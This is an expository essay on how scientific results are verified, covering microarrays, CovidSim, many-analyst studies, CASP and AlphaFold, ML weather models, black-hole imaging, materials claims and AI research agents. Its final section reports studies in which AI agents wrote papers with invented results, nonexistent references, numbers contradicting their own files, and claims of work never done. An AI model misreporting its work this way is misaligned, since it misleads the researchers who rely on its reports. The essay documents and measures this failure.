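Microarrays were also under suspicion. Several companies sold them, each with its own DNA strands, chemistry and software. In 2003 a group at the US National Institutes of Health, led by Margaret Cam, tested identical RNA on three commercial platforms. Of 185 genes whose activity had changed according to at least one platform, only four had changed according to all three. Other comparisons found better agreement. *Review of the literature examining the correlation among DNA microarray technologies* describes one in which ten laboratories measured the same RNA, and the results could depend more on the laboratory than on the platform.

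The US Food and Drug Administration needed to know whether it could rely on such data, so in 2005 it started the MicroArray Quality Control project (MAQC), which published its first results in 2006. More than 130 scientists from 51 organisations took part, according to a report in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Toxicogenomics Integrated with Environmental Sciences*. Every site received portions of the same four samples. Sample A was a standard mixture of human RNA and sample B was RNA from human brain. Sample C was 75 per cent A and 25 per cent B, and sample D was the reverse (*The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity*). Most of the seven platforms were tested at three sites, each of which measured every sample five times (*Reproducibility of microarray data*), for a total of 60 chips per platform.

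The mixtures provided a test with a known answer even though nobody knew the true activity of any gene. Suppose a gene reads 100 in sample A and 20 in sample B. Sample C should then read about 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80, and sample D about 40. If a platform reads D higher than C, scientists can tell it has made an error without opening the machine or asking its maker how it works.

The project also compared each site's list of genes that differed between A and B. On average, about 89 per cent of the genes matched when two sites used the same platform, and about 74 per cent when they used different platforms of the main type. Chance alone would produce much less overlap. If two sites each picked 1,000 genes at random from 12,000, they would share about 83, or 8 per cent.

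This test was easier than most research. RNA from the brain differs enormously from a general mixture, so thousands of genes gave a strong signal, whereas a drug may change a few dozen genes slightly. *Performance comparison of two microarray platforms to assess differential gene expression* also notes that the project measured technical variation and didn't try to answer a biological question. Still, the results make it unlikely that the platforms were mostly measuring noise. They also suggest that some of the earlier disagreement came from how researchers chose their gene lists. With few repeat measurements, a strict cut-off for statistical significance picks different genes each time. The project found that ranking genes by the size of the change gave more stable lists.

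The reference samples remained in use after RNA sequencing largely replaced microarrays. *The FDA’s Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies* reports that companies sell some of the samples and that a later phase of the project tested RNA sequencing. A laboratory with a new machine can therefore run the same samples and compare its results with the earlier ones.

### The epidemic code

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London estimated that an unchecked coronavirus epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain. Nobody outside the team's circle could examine their program, CovidSim. Neil Ferguson, who led the work, called it thousands of lines of undocumented code. In late April the team released a version that programmers from Microsoft and elsewhere had helped restructure.

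Software engineers soon criticised CovidSim's code in public. In the most widely read review, an anonymous programmer on the website Lockdown Sceptics complained that the code had few automatic tests and could give different answers from the same inputs. CovidSim uses random numbers to determine who infects whom. A computer generates these from a starting number called a *seed*, so two runs with the same seed should normally match. Researchers at Edinburgh University had found two runs that differed by about 80,000 deaths after 80 days. The developers traced this to how the program set its random numbers when it reloaded a saved population instead of building a new one, and fixed the problem.

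The Imperial team replied that such a model should be run many times and averaged, so a difference between two runs mattered little. That is a fair defence of the forecast, because the averages barely depend on any particular sequence of random numbers. But developers who expect the program's results to vary will find it harder to notice new mistakes in its code.

Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist who had helped set up a scheme for checking published code, then ran the released version independently. Most of his results were within 5 per cent of those in the March report, and he certified that its findings were reproducible. This refuted the suggestion that nobody could reproduce the published numbers. Eglen had not checked whether the code did what its authors intended (verification) or whether its assumptions about the disease were right (validation).

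Peter Coveney's team later examined how much those assumptions mattered. Highfield reports that CovidSim could magnify the uncertainty in its inputs by up to three times, and that in one scenario the rare but possible death tolls were five or six times higher than the figure from Imperial's single run. Nobody could learn this by reproducing that run perfectly. Nor could anyone compare the figure of 510,000 with what happened, because it assumed an unchecked epidemic and the government imposed a lockdown.

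### One data set, many answers

Even when the data are genuine and the code is correct, a result may depend on choices that another competent analyst would make differently. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and their colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. The teams had to decide, for example, whether to account for a player's position or league. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The teams' estimates of darker-skinned players' odds of getting a red card ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those of lighter-skinned players.

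In 2020, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on brain scans of 108 people, and no two teams analysed them in the same way. On average, 20 per cent of the teams disagreed with the majority about whether a hypothesis held. This variation was a separate problem from the false positives that Anders Eklund's team had found in the software packages. In 2022, 73 teams used the same survey data to study whether immigration reduces public support for welfare. They ran 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter showed a significant reduction, a sixth an increase, and the rest no clear effect.

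Each of these projects used a single data set, and the organisers may have picked unusually ambiguous questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) avoids much of this problem by sampling 100 published studies at random within fields and having at least five people reanalyse one claim from each. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses found nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74 per cent reached the same conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. So the typical conclusion is more robust than the red-card study might suggest, but the exact number in a paper deserves much less trust, as does its narrow margin of error, which covers chance in the data but not the analyst's choices.

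### How often results can be obtained again

That study belonged to SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). It also measured the reproduction and replication of papers published between 2009 and 2018.

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get them from the authors for only 24 per cent. The figure was 54 per cent in political science and 3 per cent in education. For some other papers, they rebuilt the data set from its original sources. They assessed 145 papers in all:

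| What the analysts had | Papers | Same numbers | Same or close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| Authors' data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Original sources only | 40 | 11% | 38% |
| All | 145 | 53% | 72% |

"Close" means that every effect was within 15 per cent of the published one and every p-value within 0.05.

Authors who share their code may also be more careful, so the table doesn't prove that sharing code improves the work. A match in the second or third row is better evidence that the analysis is right than a match in the first, because the analysts wrote their own code from the paper's description, but a mismatch there may only mean that the paper described its method badly. More recent papers were more likely to come with data, but among the papers that the team could test, the newer ones did no better.

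Earlier checks in genetics had found the same obstacle. Baggerly and Coombes cite a 2009 survey of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics*. Ten of the papers could not be reproduced even in principle, although the journal already required authors to deposit their raw data.

Replication is a harder test because it needs new evidence. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, most with samples large enough to detect the original effect easily. The new studies found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original for 55 per cent of claims and 49 per cent of papers. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the share of the variation in one thing that the other accounts for (the square of the correlation) fell from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent.

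Some of that fall was to be expected. The researchers chose only positive results to replicate, and a study is more likely to reach statistical significance, and so be published as positive, if chance has exaggerated its effect. A failed replication also doesn't show which study was wrong, because the second team may have changed something that mattered. The success rate depends on how success is defined. Thirteen ways of judging the same replications gave rates from 29 to 75 per cent, and the highest came from pooling the new data with the original, which favours the original result.

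Biomedical results have been no easier to reproduce. In the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, more than 50 teams repeated laboratory experiments from Brazilian papers. In 2025 they reported success rates between 15 and 45 per cent, depending on the criterion. The original effects were on average about 60 per cent larger than those in the repeated experiments.

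## Machine-learned predictions, 1994 to today

The mistake that ruined Geoffrey Chang's protein structures was in about ten lines of code written by a person, so someone could find and correct it. A trained neural network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and has no such lines. During training, a program gives the network examples with known answers, measures the error in each output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After enough of these steps, the formula may predict very well, although nobody has written any rules about the subject.

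Checking the equations is therefore little help. Engineers can confirm that the computer multiplies and adds the weights correctly, but a badly trained network also passes that check. Experts can't look through the weights for implausible values either, because a weight usually stands for nothing that anyone can name. Peter Coveney, whose team counted the 940 parameters in CovidSim, told Highfield that each parameter in a physical model at least represents some mechanism, such as how efficiently an infection spreads.

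That leaves testing the network on cases it wasn't trained on, which is easy to do badly. A developer who tries fifty versions on the same test cases and keeps the best has tuned the network to those cases, much as the hydrologists in Naomi Oreskes's account tuned their models to the data they had set aside. A fair test needs answers that no developer can have. Protein scientists had built such a test long before anyone needed it for neural networks.

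### Structures nobody has published

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the sequence cheaply, but measuring the shape may take years, so many groups tried to calculate it. Their success was hard to judge because they often tested their methods on proteins whose shapes they already knew.

In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Experimenters who are about to release a structure give the organisers its details. The organisers publish only the sequence, competing groups send in predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the measured one. Assessors can't compete in the parts of the experiment they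 judge (CASP, 2026).

The usual score, GDT, comes from laying the predicted chain over the measured one and counting how many amino acids land close to their true positions:

$$\text{GDT}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

where *P*₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström, *P*₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. If a prediction puts 60 per cent of the chain within 1 Å, 80 per cent within 2, 96 per cent within 4 and all of it within 8, it scores 84. A score above about 90 is roughly as good as a measurement, since two laboratories measuring the same protein also disagree a little.

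Progress was slow for most of CASP's history. Then in 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, had set an extra problem, partly because the organisers wondered whether DeepMind was cheating. His laboratory had X-ray data from a protein found in an ancient group of microbes but had failed for ten years to work out its structure, so there was no known answer to copy. The group used AlphaFold's prediction to get a starting estimate of the missing phases, the same quantity that Chang's program had got wrong, and had the structure within half an hour. A badly wrong prediction would have been very unlikely to produce a readable map.

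### The results since 2020

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report on the 2024 round, in which 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. Predictions of single proteins had hardly improved since 2022. The organisers think this is because most of them already match the measurements to within experimental error. For three targets, an assessor used the predictions to suggest corrections to the experimental structures.

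Other kinds of prediction were much less reliable:

| What the groups predicted | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Most about as close to experiment as measurement error allows |
| Several proteins joined together | Median score for the contacts between them about 0.8 out of 1 |
| RNA | Almost all poor unless a similar structure was already known |
| Small molecules attached to proteins | AlphaFold 3's median error just over 1 Å, but its mean nearly 2 Å |
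| Molecules with several distinct shapes | One accurate prediction of an unknown shape in ten targets |

*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* adds that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes to high accuracy. The groups also had to rank small molecules by how strongly they bind, which is important in drug design. The best ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.42 against experiment. Ignoring ties, it put about 71 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

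The most likely reason for the poor RNA results is a shortage of examples. The public archive released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, so the networks had far less to learn from than for proteins. AlphaFold's success with single proteins is weak evidence about its accuracy on RNA, even though it gives users the same kind of picture for both.

CASP designed its 2026 round around these weak areas, including complexes of antibodies with their targets. The organisers presented the results at a conference in Rome that began on 30 November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report by China's Xinhua news agency, says that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin won several first places. The team's program, which runs several prediction engines side by side and chooses among their answers, came first for single proteins and for immune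 complexes. These rankings only compare the program with other entrants, and the report doesn't say how close its predictions were to the measured structures.

According to press reports quoted in the forum thread *CASP17?* (2025), the test's US government grant ran out in 2025, and Google DeepMind kept it running for about a year with a one-time gift. It is awkward for a blind test to depend on a company whose systems it examines, though secret answers and independent assessors limit what a donor could gain.

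Unpublished targets have become more important now that general-purpose AI models also predict protein structures. These models were trained on much of the scientific literature, so a good score on an old CASP target may only show that the model memorised the answer. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 with controls for memorisation and concluded that it relied mostly on recall. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that AI coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't. The agents were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

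### Knowing when to believe a prediction

A biologist who uses AlphaFold on a new protein needs to know whether that prediction is right, which can't be determined from a good average score. Methods for estimating the quality of a predicted structure were already emerging when *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the assessment's seventh round. AlphaFold produces such an estimate for every amino acid in the chain.

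A predictor is *calibrated* if its confidence levels match the share of its predictions that are correct. If it assigns 90 per cent confidence to its predictions at 1,000 positions, about 900 of them should be correct. It is overconfident if only 700 are correct and underconfident if 990 are. Anyone with the true answers can check this without knowing how the predictor works.

Calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful. If 70 per cent of all positions are predicted correctly, a program that gives every position a confidence of 70 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but a biologist can't use its scores to see which positions to avoid. The confidence also has to be higher where the prediction is better.

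AlphaFold's confidence number, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100. It is a forecast of the score a position would get if somebody measured the protein, which is slightly different from a probability. To compute the real score, an assessor takes the distances from one amino acid to its neighbours within 15 Å in the measured structure, finds what share of them the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares. Because the score uses only nearby distances, two halves of a protein can each score high even if the prediction joins them at the wrong angle.

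John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind checked these forecasts in 2021 on 10,795 protein chains. The best straight line through the results was

$$\text{true score}=0.997\times\text{pLDDT}-1.17$$

so chains with an average pLDDT of 90 really scored about 88.6. That is excellent calibration on average. The correlation was 0.76, which leaves room for individual chains to do much better or worse than forecast.

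CASP tested the same ability in 2024 by giving groups about 8,000 predictions for each target and asking them to find the best ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that predictions chosen by AlphaFold 2's own estimates typically scored about 0.02 below the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05 for the best outside methods built by other groups. AlphaFold's estimates were a better guide than the outside methods, which is unusual for a black box and very different from what happened with the coding agents.

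Confidence estimates for the places where two proteins touch are less well developed, and the scores AlphaFold gives there aren't probabilities. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, convert them into probabilities using *isotonic calibration*, which relies on past predictions whose quality is known. Suppose there are 100 past predictions at each score, and 20 were good at 0.5, 50 at 0.6, 40 at 0.7 and 85 at 0.8. A higher score shouldn't mean a lower chance of success, so the method merges the two middle groups, which gives 45 per cent for both. A new prediction with a score of 0.7 then has a 45 per cent chance of being good. The conversion doesn't change the network, and it is safe only for predictions similar to the past ones it was based on.

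### Confident predictions against experimental maps

To examine how reliable AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions are, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with 102 maps from X-ray crystallography. Crystallographers often use an existing model to help calculate a map, which can bias the map toward that model. The team therefore calculated its maps without the published structures, so that the maps would favor neither those structures nor the predictions.

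Many parts of the predictions matched the maps very well, but their average correlation with the maps was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the published structures. Some of the confident predictions were distorted across the whole protein or had parts of it at the wrong angles to one another. Others had the chain or its side branches in the wrong place. The team reported that about a tenth of the highest-confidence predictions had errors large enough to matter for work such as drug design.

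Part of the gap arises because a protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. When Terwilliger's team compared pairs of structures of the same protein in different crystals, the typical difference was 0.6 Å, compared with 1.0 Å between prediction and published structure. AlphaFold 2 also doesn't account for the metals, drugs and other molecules that may be attached to a protein and change its shape. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses, which fits the evidence. Biologists can use the confidence score to judge which hypotheses are likely to be right, but they still need an experiment to determine the detail around a drug's binding site.

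AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, works differently, and its developers reported that it may invent a shape for stretches of protein that have no fixed one. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) notes that a low confidence score can warn researchers when this happens. A copy of the picture without the scores omits this warning.

### Forecasts scored every day

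Every weather forecast is a blind test, because forecasters can observe the actual weather within days. CASP has about a hundred targets every two years, while a forecasting centre can check each day's forecast against thousands of readings from weather stations, balloons and satellites. This frequent testing helped machine-learned forecasts win acceptance unusually fast.

The physical models used in forecasting work much like climate models. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GraphCast, which is instead a neural network trained on 39 years of past weather. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. It repeats this step 40 times, using its own predictions as input, to produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. GraphCast was more accurate than the best physical model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range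 Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on about 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, height and lead time.

In 2023 ECMWF began showing forecasts from several companies' neural networks beside its own so that meteorologists could compare them. Its own network, AIFS, went into regular service in February 2025. AIFS did up to 20 per cent better than the physical model on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, but ECMWF kept running both. In December 2025 the US weather agency NOAA also put machine-learned forecasts into service, including a system that combines a set of physical forecasts with a set of learned ones. NOAA acknowledged that its new global network was worse than its physical model at forecasting the strength of tropical cyclones.

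The networks still depend on the physical models. They learn from records of past weather made by fitting a physical model to old observations, and the starting point for each forecast usually comes from a physical model too. The two kinds of forecast therefore share some errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

One reason for the trouble with strong storms is that most early networks were trained to minimise average squared error, which favours vague forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two towns, with an even chance for each. A forecast of 10 mm in one town and none in the other has an error of 0 if it is right and 10² + 10² = 200 if it is wrong, or 100 on average. A forecast of 5 mm in both towns always has an error of 5² + 5² = 50, half as much, although it describes weather that can't happen.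 Later systems reduce this problem by making many forecasts, each of which can place the rain in a single town.

Weather unlike any in its training records is harder for a network to forecast. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed every strong tropical cyclone (categories 3 to 5) from a network's training records, and the network then predicted weaker storms in place of the strongest ones. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the network could forecast them there with some skill, evidently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in the same year that ECMWF's physical model still forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than the leading networks did. The networks tended to underestimate the records, and their errors were larger the further a record exceeded the old one.

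Daily scores do little to reveal poor forecasts of record events, because records are rare and one bad forecast barely changes the average over a year. The average mostly reflects performance on ordinary days, when people need forecasts less.

A warming climate should produce more unprecedented weather. Thomas Rackow and colleagues at ECMWF tested three networks on simulated weather from a world 2.9 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. The networks still made skilful short forecasts, which suggests that storms and fronts behave in much the same way there. But two of the three drifted towards the colder climate they had been trained on. This drift matters little in a forecast for next week but would be serious in one for 2080, so a network's skill at forecasting weather does not guarantee skill at projecting climate.

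### A picture made by calculation

Scientists can't check a picture of a black hole by waiting to see what happens, and the Event Horizon Telescope's pictures depend partly on how each program fills gaps in the recordings. In 2018, before publishing its first image, of the black hole in the galaxy M87, the collaboration split its imaging experts into four teams and kept the teams from discussing their results with each other for about seven weeks. Two teams used an older method and two used newer ones. All four pictures showed a ring of about the same size, brighter at the bottom.

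The teams had the same recordings and had presumably all seen drawings of what a black hole should look like, so the collaboration also ran a test with known answers. It calculated the recordings that the telescopes would have made of four invented objects: a ring, a crescent, a filled disc and a pair of blobs. It ran the imaging programs on these with tens of thousands of combinations of settings and kept the ones that recovered all four shapes well. When it used those settings on the real recordings, the ring appeared again. The disc was the most useful of the four shapes, because a program that tended to draw a hole regardless of the data would have put one in the disc.

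Makoto Miyoshi and colleagues in Japan reanalysed the public data in 2022 and found a bright core and some knots instead of a ring, which they attributed to the pattern of gaps between the telescopes. The collaboration rejected their analysis, and several other outside groups recovered the ring. In 2024 the collaboration published an image from observations made a year after the first ones, with an extra telescope in Greenland. The ring was the same size, but its brightest part had shifted by about 30 degrees. This replication answered a doubt about the original recordings that analysing them with more programs could not have settled.

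The programs behind these images do not use neural networks, but the astronomers may soon need them. Doboszewski and Elder point out that the image from the 2021 observations appeared only in 2025, and that a larger array will record far more data. They argue that a network's opacity matters less here than it seems, provided four conditions hold. The training examples must cover a wide range of possibilities, and scientists must track the biases that each choice introduces. Scientists should also test the method where they already know the answer, and where they don't, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

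One example of opacity doing no harm comes from the Hubble Space Telescope. More than 11,000 volunteers marked the trails that asteroids had left in its pictures, and a network trained on their work then searched the whole archive. The network flagged 2,487 possible new trails. Astronomers looked at each one and confirmed 1,701, which they could do without knowing how the network had chosen them. This check catches only false trails. To estimate how many trails the network missed, somebody would have to search a sample of pictures by eye.

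A case from cosmology shows why training examples matter. Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a network to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contains from the properties of a single galaxy, and it was accurate to about 10 per cent. When they gave it galaxies from a different simulation program, it failed. The network had learned something specific to the first program that was hard to identify. If the astronomers had tested it only on galaxies from that program, they would have had no reason to doubt it.

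PRIMO, a machine-learning method used in 2023 to make a sharper image of the M87 black hole, carries a similar risk. It learned from 30,720 pictures of simulated black holes, and it fills in detail finer than the telescopes can resolve by assuming that the real object resembles them. Doboszewski and Elder report a good test in which the developers trained PRIMO on random blotches instead, and it still reconstructed black holes, though less efficiently. The ring itself has been observed, but the finer detail remains a prediction, because no other method can confirm it until a larger array observes the same ring.

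Doboszewski and Elder do find that opacity is a problem in one case, the simulations of gas around our own galaxy's black hole. None of these simulations matches all eleven observations, and six that initially seemed to match failed when the researchers ran them for longer. The fault might be in the physics, the numerical method or the observations, and nobody can trace which assumption is responsible. Opacity hinders repairing a method much more than it hinders finding out that the method is wrong. The argument is convincing for images of a familiar object but weaker at the frontier of research, where truly independent methods are scarce.

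### New materials, announced too soon

On 29 November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that a network called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were the most stable. A crystal counts as stable here if no combination of other known materials with the same ingredients has lower energy. The network proposed candidates, and researchers checked them with density functional theory. That is a real check, but it is also a calculation, which usually treats each crystal as perfectly ordered and at absolute zero. It doesn't show whether anyone can make the material.

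Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, both experienced materials chemists, examined a sample of DeepMind's list of predicted structures and found little that was at once new, believable and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and a good number contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. DeepMind had reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. This is good evidence that some of the predictions are right but little evidence about the rest, since chemists had made those 736 because they were among the easier ones to think of or to make.

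On the same day, a group led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley described the A-Lab, in which robots mix and heat powders using recipes that software has chosen. The group reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. To identify a product, the laboratory fired X-rays at the powder, and a program compared the resulting pattern of peaks with the pattern calculated for the target.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues went through these patterns by hand and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. The predicted crystals were ordered, with two metals alternating in fixed positions, for example. The group's main objection was that in about two-thirds of the products the same metals were probably scattered at random over those positions, so these products were already known compounds. The two arrangements give almost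 the same X-ray pattern, except that the ordered one adds a few weak peaks. A program that checks only how well the pattern fits the target can overlook the missing peaks, but a chemist who has seen the known compound before is much more likely to ask about them.

Ceder's group answered that a person could analyse the patterns better than the program, and that the aim had been to show what a robot laboratory can do. The robots did make most of the requested powders, which remains an achievement. But the claim that the compounds were new depended on the program's analysis, which the group had not tested blind. Before announcing the results, the group could have given the program powders of known ordered and disordered compounds and counted its mistakes.

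### When the prediction becomes the data

In the materials case, a chemist could still re-examine the powder. Thomas Burger, a computational biologist at Grenoble Alpes University, worries about cases where there would be nothing to re-examine. Biologists have begun to use generative AI, which produces new examples resembling those it learned from, to fill in missing measurements, create comparison groups of patients and reduce the number of animals in experiments. Öz describes Burger's review of ten such uses, which separates those that suggest an experiment from those that replace one. If a network wrongly recommends a drug, a laboratory test will probably show that the drug doesn't work, but if it adds a pattern to the measurements, that pattern becomes part of the evidence.

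This can happen even when the output looks realistic. Suppose a treatment appears to raise the level of a protein by 1 unit in 10 patients, and the standard deviation between patients is 2 units. The standard error is 2/√10, or 0.63, so the effect is only 1.6 times its standard error and could easily be chance. Now suppose a network trained on those 10 patients generates 90 more with the same average and spread. The standard error calculated for 100 patients is 2/√100, or 0.2, which makes the effect five times its standard error. But the extra patients add no information, because their errors depend entirely on the original 10.

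Burger thinks a subtler danger is more common than a wholly invented effect. Turning raw signals from a laboratory machine into a list of proteins takes many steps of computation, and a generative program in the middle could strengthen or weaken a real signal without leaving a trace. It could also hide a treatment that works. Burger describes what could happen and doesn't count published findings that have gone wrong this way. Laboratories can guard against it with fairly little effort by marking which values a network generated, keeping the raw measurements, and repeating the analysis without the generated values. If the effect disappears, only a new experiment with real patients can show whether it is real.

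## Testing and re-running AI systems that write research claims

A biologist who uses AlphaFold still chooses the protein and decides what the predicted shape means. Developers have since built AI systems that take over such decisions. These systems search the literature, choose an analysis, write and run the code, and then write up their findings as a report or a complete paper.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to Adam, a laboratory robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam stored its competing hypotheses as statements in formal logic that the scientists could read. Today's systems run on large language models, neural networks that produce text, so their reasons for choosing an analysis are much harder to inspect.

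Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, is one such system. A user gives it a data set and a goal, and it works for up to 12 hours, writing 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers in an average run (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). FARS, from the company Analemma, chooses its own topics within AI research. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that it wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, at a cost of about $1,120 each.

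### Scoring Kosmos one statement at a time

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked outside scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The scientists couldn't see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited, so they had to run their own analysis or search the literature themselves. They supported 79.4 per cent of the statements:

| Type of statement | Supported |
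|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |

These percentages correspond to 47 of 55 statements, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19. With only 19 statements about interpretations, the true rate for them could plausibly lie anywhere between about 36 and 77 per cent. Kosmos's developers also chose the three reports, which they called representative. But the test was demanding, because the scientists had to reach each result independently.

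Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims. If a fifth of them are wrong, each discovery has about five errors, and the reader doesn't know which claims are wrong. Mitchener and colleagues say Kosmos tends to overstate its conclusions and to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important.

One of their examples contains both a success and an error of this kind. Kosmos received measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice that researchers had cooled, which protects the brain from injury. It reached the same main conclusion as the researchers' still unpublished analysis, that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then ruled out that the brains were also making these chemicals from scratch. The data couldn't support that, because they recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the cells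 were making it.

### Papers checked against their own files

Tang and colleagues selected 88 volunteer reviewers, 55 of whom reviewed 140 of the FARS papers. They could consult the code, logs and raw output. The reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 papers, or 28 per cent. They reported poor experimental design in 23 per cent of the 282 reviews, invented results in 7 per cent and references that didn't exist in 6 per cent. The average rating was 3.2 out of 10, where 6 would mean acceptance at a leading conference. Many papers had only one reviewer, so more reviewers would probably have found more problems.

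Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three AI agents write 39 computer science papers each. An agent here is a language model that can run programs and use the results to decide what to do next. Two of the human researchers then checked every paper against its files. They also submitted the papers to an automated reviewer that saw only the text:

| Agent | Results or methods don't match the files | Faulty references | Too little evidence | Automated reviewer's score |
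|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 41% | 4.9 |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 26% | 5.5 |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 82% | 4.2 |

The automated reviewer preferred Claude Code's papers to Codex's, even though Claude Code's contradicted their own files six times as often. It also scored Claude Code's papers slightly higher on average than papers people had submitted to the same conference. A paper's text alone evidently gives little indication of whether the work behind it took place.

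*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test with newer models. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed what a good one must contain. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers, which another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, checked against the scientists' conditions. None of the papers met them all, and 114 failed at least one test of integrity. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never done.

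The 114 failures look much worse than the 28 per cent for FARS partly because the rules were stricter. Each paper had to pass all of its roughly 18 integrity checks. If failures were independent, an agent with a 95 per cent chance of passing each check would produce a clean paper only about four times in ten.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, asked whether the agents in that test had made up their numbers. They checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers against the agents' files by hand. Of the 53 results that lacked support, 47 appeared in the files, but the papers misreported what they were. For example, one paper gave 0.045 as its method's error, when the figure was a standard deviation from a different experiment.

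A reader who searched the files for 0.045 would find it, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that this kind of search accepts about nine in ten misplaced or missing numbers. Their program also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers and approves the paper's number only if it matches better than all ten. People agreed with 78 of the program's 85 approvals. The program approves only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest are also correct, so a missing approval is not evidence of a mistake.

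### References that do not exist

Invented references have already reached published work. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues counted more than 4,000 in studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found some in computing education papers that had passed peer review. Several of these references combined a real title with the wrong authors, journal or year. But many references that looked invented came from human mistakes or errors in a publisher's database.

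AI systems vary a lot in how accurately they cite papers. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) checked 641 references supplied by AI models from mid-2025. ChatGPT's Deep Research tool invented none, and 78 per cent of its references were correct in every detail. Google's Gemini invented the most. Overall, wrong details were much more common than invented papers.

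A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is the easiest of these errors to catch, because anyone can look it up. Checking whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it takes longer.

### Tests with planted or known answers

A known-answer test for an AI system needs questions that the system hasn't seen. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) created such questions by inserting 100 errors into ten published psychology papers, then asked AI systems to find them. The systems each found between 30 and 71 of the errors. They all missed the same seven, which Litvak had made by deleting information from the paper instead of adding a mistake. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence would have got a perfect score.

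Zhang and colleagues tested the automated reviewer in a similar way, on 200 conference papers that they knew had been accepted or rejected. Its reviews favoured accepting 76 per cent of the papers that people had accepted, but also 52 per cent of those they had rejected.

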